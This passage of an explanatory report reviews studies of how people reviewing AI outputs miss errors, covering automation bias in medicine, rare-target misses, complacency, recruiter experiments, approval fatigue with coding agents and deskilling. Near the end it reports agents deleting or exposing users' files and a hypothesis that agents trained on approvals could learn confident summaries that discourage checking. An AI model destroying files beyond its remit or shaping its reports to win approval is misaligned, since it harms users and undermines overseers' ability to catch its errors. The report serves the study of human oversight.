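- In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one.
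- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise what it meant.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect and failed to fix it.

In about two-thirds of the misses, the participant never tested for a specific way the code might be wrong. In most of these cases, a manager looking at the activity log would have seen a reviewer at work.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which defects they had missed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed, and their average confidence was only slightly higher for defects they had fixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

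More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, perhaps because people often don't learn where an agent's code is likely to fail by using it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments show that people can follow wrong advice even when they are capable of finding the right answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, studied 27 radiologists who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

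*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the system's suggestions were correct, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced ones were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. An organisation that observed its reviewers only when the system was right would therefore have learned little about which of them could catch its errors.

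The wrong suggestions probably did less harm than the fall in accuracy implies, because the correct ones may have helped radiologists reach answers they would otherwise have missed. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the same radiologists' unaided ratings of the same scans.

Wrong advice can also make people less likely to notice an error by changing where they look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly, apparently because the missing flags gave them less reason to search.

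*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the best recent trial of wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Half received error-free suggestions, while the others received suggestions with deliberate errors on three of the patients.

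About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the average scores at 73.3% with the flawed suggestions and 84.9% with the error-free ones. If the whole difference of 11.6 points came from the three patients with planted errors, the loss on those patients was about 23 points. (The newsletter attributes the loss to using AI, but both groups had AI. The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better with none.)

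Other clinical studies found similar results. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians diagnosing autism in children were right 62.5% of the time when their software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it didn't. Their confidence didn't correlate with the software's accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the clinicians saw visual explanations that might have exposed the bias.

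None of these results separates egregious errors from mild ones. The mammography figures are broken down by the radiologist's experience, not by whether the suggestion was one category off or several. The errors in the ChatGPT trial were all meant to be clinically significant, so the scores can't show whether physicians are more likely to resist worse errors. The medical experiments are good evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors, but they provide almost no evidence about whether doctors catch the worst errors.

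These studies also contain far more errors than most real work does. The suggestions were wrong for 24% of the mammograms and half of the flawed ChatGPT cases, and rarer errors may well be harder to catch.

### Checking a recommendation against a document

Reviewers can do better when they can check each recommendation against a written record. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for debt-collection cases in Los Angeles, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When the person being sued doesn't respond, the court can grant the debt collector a default judgment only if the paperwork meets certain legal requirements. The assistant marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages it relied on.

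Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and then had them review 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, could use the assistant. The researchers did not plant its mistakes, but they could identify them because at least three trained research assistants had independently checked every case.

The assistant made about 100 mistakes in some 1,400 recommendations, judging from its accuracy on the seven requirements. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the mistakes, but don't give an overall rate. Some students accepted the assistant's mistakes, since students without it tended to do slightly better on the requirements it got wrong. But the assistant was right often enough that students who had it were still 5.3 percentage points more accurate overall.

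The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with mammography. If the assistant gives 4 December as the date of a debtor's last payment, a student can open the cited page and check it, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggested rating has to rely on a judgement about the same image. The law students also had more than twice as long per case as the court's staff, who average about four minutes.

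### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer can notice an error and still not correct it. In the coding experiment, participants recognised four defects that they never managed to fix. They suspected a problem and had the authority to act, so the obstacle was probably the repair itself.

The teaching-video experiment seems at first to show a much larger gap between noticing errors and acting on them. Experts revised their own scores 21% of the time when they saw a planted error and 17% of the time when the AI was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their scores.

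But leaving a score alone was often the right response. If an expert correctly gave a video 5 for its use of examples and then saw that the AI had given it 1, noticing the AI's mistake was a reason to keep the 5. By the researchers' count, only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the wrong score and away from the right one. That is about 11 revisions out of 312 opportunities.

The low revision rate is therefore more reassuring than it looks, but it does not show what these experts would have done if the AI's score had taken effect unless they changed it. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment under that condition and count how many planted errors remained.

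Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to disagreement. They showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

When the AI contradicted a view that people were nearly certain of, they moved further towards the AI's answer than when they were unsure. A standard probability calculation would give the opposite result. Suppose the AI is four times as likely to say "over 21" when that is true as when it is false. Someone who gave "over 21" a 50% chance should move up 30 points, to 80%, while someone who gave it a 5% chance should move up only 12 points, to about 17%.

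The pattern held whether or not the AI was right, and whether or not participants had information about its accuracy. So a recommendation can shift a reviewer's estimate most when it looks most wrong to them. This doesn't show that people abandon their confident judgements, because someone who moves from 5% to 30% still thinks the person is probably under 21.

### Does one obvious mistake make people more careful?

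Some people say that the more obvious an error is, the more often reviewers catch it. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the coding experiment recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, and said that this "snapped me out of it". The experiment offers only weak support for the claim.

Participants fixed 40% of silent defects when a visible failure had come earlier in the same round of three tasks, and 39% when it hadn't. This is only a rough test of before and after, because the 39% includes defects from the second round, and everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

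The order of the tasks seemed to matter more. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The count of fixed defects may also be off by one, because the two groups total 13 but the overall rate of 40% implies 14. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, the comparison becomes 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14 on a simple test that doesn't account for repeated measurements of the same people).

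Feedback on missed errors may have helped participants more than a visible failure did. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had fared, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and participants were better at interpreting what they found. Practice could explain part of the rise, and so could suspicion of the experiment. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", and a reviewer at work has no such reason to expect one.

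An obvious mistake may also make people less willing to use a tool, without making them better at checking it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

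The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, a turn with it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. So their bids fell much less than the tool's apparent value did, though they may have had other doubts, such as whether they could write a good prompt.

Anthis and colleagues predicted that failures on simple diagrams, which should look like more blatant mistakes, would lower bids more than failures on complex ones, but they found no significant difference. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool rather than care in reviewing its work, but it gives no sign that blatant failures make people more wary than less surprising ones.

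### Severe errors that look normal

A reviewer notices an error when the recommendation conflicts with something they can see, remember or test. The harm from an error usually happens later, often to someone the reviewer will never meet, so it can't alert the reviewer unless they stop to work out what would happen if the recommendation were wrong.

A serious error in court paperwork can look ordinary. In California, a debt collector has four years from the last payment to sue. If the last payment was on 3 March 2019, a claim filed on 20 February 2023 is valid, but one filed on 20 April 2023 should fail completely. A reviewer will notice the problem only by finding both dates and comparing them. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

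Their experiment also included defects of differing severity, although these were in the debt collectors' paperwork and were not errors by the AI. Students working without the assistant rejected 73% of the cases with defects that should have prevented a judgment, 61% of those with defects that should have reduced the sum, and 86% of those with minor defects that the collector could have corrected.

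The students rejected sound cases on minor grounds 31% of the time, compared with 18% and 7% for the two more serious kinds, so catching more minor defects does not mean they were better at spotting them. Taking both rates into account, their sensitivity was about 1.5 for defects that should have prevented a judgment, 1.8 for those that should have reduced it and 1.6 for minor ones. These figures are rough because the two serious groups had only 11 and 18 defects, but there is no sign that severity made a defect much easier to recognise.

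Reviewers sometimes miss an error because they don't know enough about the subject to notice it. One of the teaching videos placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first watched the video. One of them said they didn't know enough biology to judge.

People can miss an error when the evidence for it is convincing, even if they already have the right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered medical questions and then saw an AI system's answers with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

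In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23.

The physicians judged the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have read them generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues had told them to judge the sources separately from the answer, but people can't always do that. The groups are small, and the study didn't grade the wrong answers by how much they would harm a patient. Even so, the difference is large among physicians who had answered correctly moments earlier.

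## Does review get worse as the machine gets better?

A better machine gives its reviewers fewer errors to find, and they may then catch a smaller share of them.

There are three separate reasons to expect review to get worse as the machine gets better. People miss a larger share of things that rarely appear, they pay less attention to automation that performs steadily, and they gain less from checking when nearly every check finds nothing wrong.

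### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of checking luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarest, people tended to give up in less time than they usually needed to find one.

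In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the rarity of targets mainly changed people's threshold for saying "yes" and had little effect on their sensitivity. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* reports that several attempts to get people to use a better threshold failed. A short period of searching with many targets and full feedback did help.

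Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 screeners at the end of their training. The screeners were worse at finding threats when 5% or fewer of the simulated bags contained one than when half did.

Some of the misses happen because people have become so used to pressing "no" that they press it before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) tried the same thing with harder searches, including images of baggage, a large effect remained.

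A higher threshold can also be the right response when errors are rare. The reluctant reviewer in the earlier table had a sensitivity of about 2.0 and caught 46% of errors when the machine was wrong 10% of the time. That reviewer's threshold was the best possible if misses and needless overrides count equally. When the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer's best threshold is higher and catches just 10% of errors, because a lower one would override too many correct recommendations. But if a miss does 100 times the harm of a needless override, the best threshold then catches 84%. So a falling catch rate is a problem mainly where misses do far more harm than needless overrides, as in baggage and cancer screening.

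In all of these experiments, people looked for an object in a picture. The same thing probably happens when people check risk scores or computer code, but the percentages could be quite different.

### Steady automation gets less attention

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of what pilots and engineers call complacency. Participants used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for engine malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one.

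Some participants used a system that caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while others used one whose reliability switched between high and low every 10 minutes. People with the changeable system noticed 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for people with the steady system. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

This result is better evidence about steadiness than about quality, though it is often described as a problem with automation that is too good. Some people with a steady system had one that caught nearly nine malfunctions in ten, but others had one that caught little more than half. The effect could therefore come from a mediocre machine that never changes as well as from one that improves and then stays the same.

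The participants also had other tasks. When the researchers made monitoring the only task, people noticed nearly all the failures, whether or not the system's reliability was steady. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts too, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

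### Checking a good machine pays less

Even a fully alert reviewer may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes this with a simple model of hiring.

Each candidate is either good or bad. The machine gives a signal between 0 and 1, and the more precise the machine, the more its signals cluster near the right end. The recruiter works out from the signal how likely the candidate is to be good. The recruiter can then either go with the likelier verdict or pay a cost C to check the candidate properly, which always gives the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1, the rule is:

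**check if C < probability that the candidate is good < 1 − C**

Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, so the recruiter checks unless they are at least 90% sure after seeing the machine's output. The model then gives these results.

| Machine's accuracy alone | Share of candidates checked | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
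| 94% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

Between 75% and 87.5% accuracy, a better machine leads to worse decisions. The recruiter's choice to check less is reasonable, because it means 39 fewer checks per 100 candidates in exchange for 0.6 more errors. But the employer, who is harmed by the errors and doesn't do the checking, may prefer the worse machine.

The loss is small, and it disappears once the machine is good enough. The model also assumes that checking never fails, so a recruiter who checks can only help. It therefore implies that distrusting the machine improves decisions, which wouldn't be true of reviewers who make mistakes.

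### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters for an hour each. They read 44 job applications, one at a time, and decided whom to interview for a job that needed strong maths. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were right. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

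He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and told them how accurate it was. They judged 4 applications alone and 8 with the AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figures for recruiters with AI are the average for recruiters without it plus the AI's estimated effect.

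| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

This experiment does not prove that better AI makes reviewers worse, though people often cite it as proof. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI did better only on the measure that also counted how confident they were, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

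The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. If either AI changed how much effort recruiters made, it was the 75% AI, whose users slowed down. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application hardly differed between the groups. So the experiment suggests that a mediocre AI can make people more careful, rather than that a good one makes them less careful.

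Taken at face value, the table also gives a rough estimate that recruiters corrected about 94% of the mistakes made by the 75% AI and about 52% of those made by the 85% AI. Such a large drop is doubtful, because 94% is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time by themselves. Recruiters who ignored the 75% AI completely would have agreed with it about 61% of the time, more than the 53% in the table. The 53% comes from a regression, so it may not be a plain average.

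Dell'Acqua writes that most of the worse AI's benefit came from experienced recruiters and that people with that AI learned to work with it better. But that AI's advantage over no AI was almost the same in the first and second halves of the 32 applications, which doesn't fit very well with the claim about learning.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the AI that was 85% accurate would have made much better decisions without the recruiters, who brought its accuracy down to about 74%. He also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate. The recruiters' instructions differed only in the accuracy figures and in phrases such as performing "very well" or "well", which is a weak treatment, and the p-value only just reached significance. He is more optimistic that the difference in time would replicate, which seems right given the size of the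 gap.

Later research supports the claim about effort more than the claim about accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people also put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. No later experiment described here found that replacing a better AI with a worse one improves the final decisions.

### Did human review cancel the gains from stronger models?

A Yale trial from December 2025 didn't test human review, but several accounts in 2026 said it had found that review removed the advantage of stronger AI models. For example, Fuqua (2026), in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, describes reviewers editing strong work back towards the average.

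In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave most of them one of 13 language models to use as a chatbot for tasks such as analysing data or writing a report. Experts graded the results out of 7, and also graded answers that the models produced by themselves.

On tasks that needed no other software, people without AI averaged 3.5. The models' own answers scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best model averaged more than 6. People working with a model scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, which was better than the weakest models did alone but much worse than the strongest did.

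Merali concludes that people actively degraded the strongest models' work, which is possible, but the participants may never have seen those 6-point answers. They wrote their own prompts, could have used the model for only part of the task, and earned the same basic pay however long they took. A reviewer, by contrast, starts from a finished recommendation.

An earlier trial had a different result. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, and a tenfold increase in the model's computing power raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. On the later trial's scale, that would be roughly 0.3 points, just above the top of that trial's margin of error. The two trials may disagree less than they seem to, and neither is evidence that people do worse work with a stronger model.

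### People who approve what AI agents do

All three mechanisms apply to people who review coding agents. Most of an agent's requests are harmless, and it behaves much the same way from hour to hour. The person approving its requests is also often busy with something else, the condition under which complacency appeared in the flight simulator.

Checking a request also takes far longer than approving it. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to work out what a command would do. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks every request will spend over eight hours for each harmful one they see. If one in 100 is harmful, they will spend 50 minutes.

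Developers and researchers think people eventually stop paying attention to what they approve, and they call this *approval fatigue*. Some published figures fit this. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users do so in over 40%.

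None of these figures measures fatigue. If 95% of requests are fine, an excellent reviewer will approve about 95% of all requests. To show fatigue, a developer would need to know which requests were harmful and whether people caught fewer of them as the number of requests grew. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have become careless about approvals, or found it more useful to watch the agent and step in when something looked wrong.

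#### What 290 reports of file misuse show

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files and judged that user review played a part in 105. That figure is not a count of cases in which people approved something they should have stopped.

In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had set the agent to go ahead without asking, so nobody reviewed the action. In 31, including six of those 80, a request did appear but didn't include enough information about what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and doesn't show that the script could delete files or copy a password.

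Zhong and colleagues classed only 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm. They classed another 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. Faults in the model played a part in 168 of the 290, and faults in the software that runs the model and sets its permissions played a part in 218.

The reports come mainly from software developers' bug trackers, along with social media, forums and blogs. People post when something goes wrong, so the collection can't show how often review fails or prevents harm. It does show how bad a failure can be, since 40% of the incidents and attacks with known outcomes caused harm that nobody could fully undo.

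Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative requests drive people to allow everything. Some of their cases fit this conclusion. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and later lost 90% of the project. But that user had a specific task in mind and may not have been tired of requests. The paper cites earlier work as evidence of approval fatigue, and its own reports can't show whether people grew less careful as requests accumulated.

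#### Better evidence from medicine

Hospital software has sent doctors warnings and reminders for decades, so researchers have had longer to study the effects of repetition. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to act on a reminder. They also acted less often when more of the reminders were repeats.

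Clinicians didn't become less responsive to a new kind of alert over the months. The problem therefore seems to have been the number of alerts and how many contained nothing new, rather than a gradual loss of interest. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may have more urgent problems for the doctor to deal with. Still, it measured a change in behaviour, which the published figures on agents don't.

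Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that review could also get worse because training makes agents better at winning approval. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. The paper doesn't test this.

### Do reviewers lose the skill to step in?

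The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But taking over requires practised skills, and operators no longer get that practice when the machine does the work. The cases that still reach them may also require more skill than the job did before, because the machine handles the easy ones.

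She distinguished this loss of skill from a loss of *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is going on at the moment. An operator who has been controlling a chemical plant by hand knows how it has behaved for the past hour. One who suddenly has to take over may not have time to work that out. An operator can lose track of the situation within minutes, whereas skills usually take much longer to fade.

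Bainbridge also warned that operators in 1983 relied on skills they had learned before automation, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. The same worry applies to Allegheny County's hotline, where many of the workers had learned to screen calls before the risk score existed.

Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and put it more strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They cite a wide range of research, but not all of it concerns lasting loss of ability. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which could simply mean that they were doing less of the work at the time.

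The evidence on situation awareness is fairly good. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled earlier experiments and found that more automation improved performance while it worked, but reduced people's awareness of the situation and made them worse at coping when it failed. These harms were greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and chose what to do, as AI agents do.

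Some skills fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A reviewer's job is much more like these last three tasks.

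The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

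A six-point fall within months is large enough to worry about, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use the AI. The patients who had procedures without it may have differed between the two periods, and so may the doctors' workload. The study also involved only 19 doctors, all experienced. A randomised trial is worth running because this study is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

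*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment relevant to Bainbridge's point about successors. In it, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The experiment covered a single short task, so the gap might close with further practice, but people who learn less about code will probably be worse at checking it.

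Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The experienced users who interrupt their agents more often may already be adapting.

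### Fewer errors can still mean a safer system

A better machine makes fewer errors, so in many cases the system is safer even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. In the experiment with hidden tools, people missed 7% of the common tools and 30% of the rarest, but that came to 35 missed common tools per 1,000 images and only 3 missed rare ones.

The formula for errors after review shows how far the catch rate has to fall before a more accurate machine leads to more errors. If a machine is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, 4% of all recommendations are still wrong after review. If a new machine is wrong 5% of the time, more errors will get through only if the catch rate drops below 20%. If it is wrong 3% of the time, fewer errors will get through even without review.

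Poor review can still raise the total number of errors by adding new ones. The recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate made its results worse by overriding it too often, not by paying too little attention. With a very good machine, a less attentive reviewer may even do less damage, and it is fair to ask whether review is worth having.

The objection is weaker when some errors do much more harm than others. If the earlier machine makes 90 small errors that each do 1 unit of harm and 10 serious ones that each do 20, a reviewer who catches 60% of each kind leaves 40 errors and 116 units of harm. If a new machine makes only 10 small errors but still makes all 10 serious ones, and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 20% for each kind, 16 errors remain and do 168 units of harm. A developer who reports only the overall error rate would call this a big improvement, even though the remaining errors do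 more harm.

Organisations also tend to give a better machine more to do. If the share of wrong decisions falls from 4% to 0.8%, but the organisation uses the machine for 10,000 decisions instead of 1,000, the number of wrong decisions doubles from 40 to 80. This may still be an improvement if people would have made more mistakes in the other 9,000 decisions, but it may be worse if the machine can now do things that nobody delegated before, such as deleting files.

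An average error rate can also hide sudden failures. Suppose the new machine is normally wrong 1% of the time, but a fault like Allegheny's occasionally raises this to 50%, and its reviewer catches only 20% of errors with or without the fault. The old system let 4% through, so the new one is better on average unless the fault is present more than about 8% of the time, or one month in twelve. But in a month with the fault, 40% of decisions are still wrong after review, and the people who would have to take over have had the least practice.

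## Which ways of presenting a recommendation help reviewers catch errors?

An organisation can't prevent every sudden failure of its software, but it can choose what reviewers see and when they see it. For example, it can ask them for their own judgement first, or show them arguments instead of a verdict. Many such measures make people less inclined to follow the machine, which helps when it is wrong and can hurt when it is right. If e is the machine's error rate, the overall effect is:

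**change in accuracy = e × gain when the machine is wrong − (1 − e) × loss when it is right**

Suppose a measure raises reviewers' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the machine's recommendation is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the recommendation is correct. It raises overall accuracy only if the machine is wrong more than 20% of the time. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, overall accuracy falls by almost 4 points, although the measure may still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are harmful enough.

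### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who see a recommendation first may anchor on it, so an obvious remedy is to show it only after they have judged the case themselves. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, with two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, software that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see the software's rating and then confirm or change it, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

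In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read about three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. One group first saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement without the rating on screen. The other group did these steps in the opposite order.

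| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong: confirming or changing its rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right: own judgement, correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The large difference in the top row reflects how much damage wrong advice does, because it compares people who hadn't yet seen the advice with people who had. The middle row is a better test of whether judging first protects reviewers, because both groups had seen the advice. The difference there could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). At least 17 of the 49 people who had judged the case correctly gave up their answer once they saw the AI's.

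Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong verdict. The counts imply that another 67 wrongly settled on "medium", and they seem to have chosen it as a compromise between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's verdict. Counting only those who accepted the AI's verdict would have missed most of the harm.

The bottom row has the same limitation as the top one. It shows that correct advice helped people, but it doesn't show that judging first made their final decisions worse. An organisation could keep the 66.2% by making the first judgement final, but that would also prevent correct advice from helping anyone.

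The second experiment was larger and preregistered, with 260 participants and nine cases, three of which came with wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous witness statements and asked for judgements of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had seen the wrong advice gave an average of 28, compared with 18 for those who hadn't. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the average was 71 for people who had seen the wrong advice and 80 for those who hadn't. Correct advice made no significant difference this time, perhaps because the evidence was clear enough without it.

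The benefit of judging first again disappeared when participants had to confirm or change the AI's rating. Among those who judged first, 31.3% were right in all three cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Every wrong rating was a complete reversal of what the evidence suggested, so these were large errors. Judging first didn't measurably protect the final decision from them. The experiments included no small errors, so they can't show whether judging first works better or worse as errors grow.

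Agudo and colleagues suggest having a person decide first, using the AI for a second opinion, and asking a third party to settle any disagreement, but they didn't test this. The organisation would have the first judgement on record, so a reviewer who later changed it to "medium" couldn't hide a sharp disagreement with the AI.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found a small benefit that did last into the final decision. They had 1,888 online workers predict either whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, or whether borrowers would default. Some saw a model's risk score from the start, while others predicted once before seeing it and again afterward.

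In the bail task, people who made their own prediction before seeing the model's score closed 60% of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the model, compared with 46% for people who saw the score immediately. In the loan task, the figures were 82% and 68%. Part of the gain came from practice. The predictions people made before seeing the score were already better than those of people who never saw a score, apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases.

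Judging first also reduced racial bias. Participants' risk ratings were higher than the score for Black defendants and lower for white defendants. This gap was 2.3 percentage points among people who saw the score immediately and 0.6 points among those who judged first.

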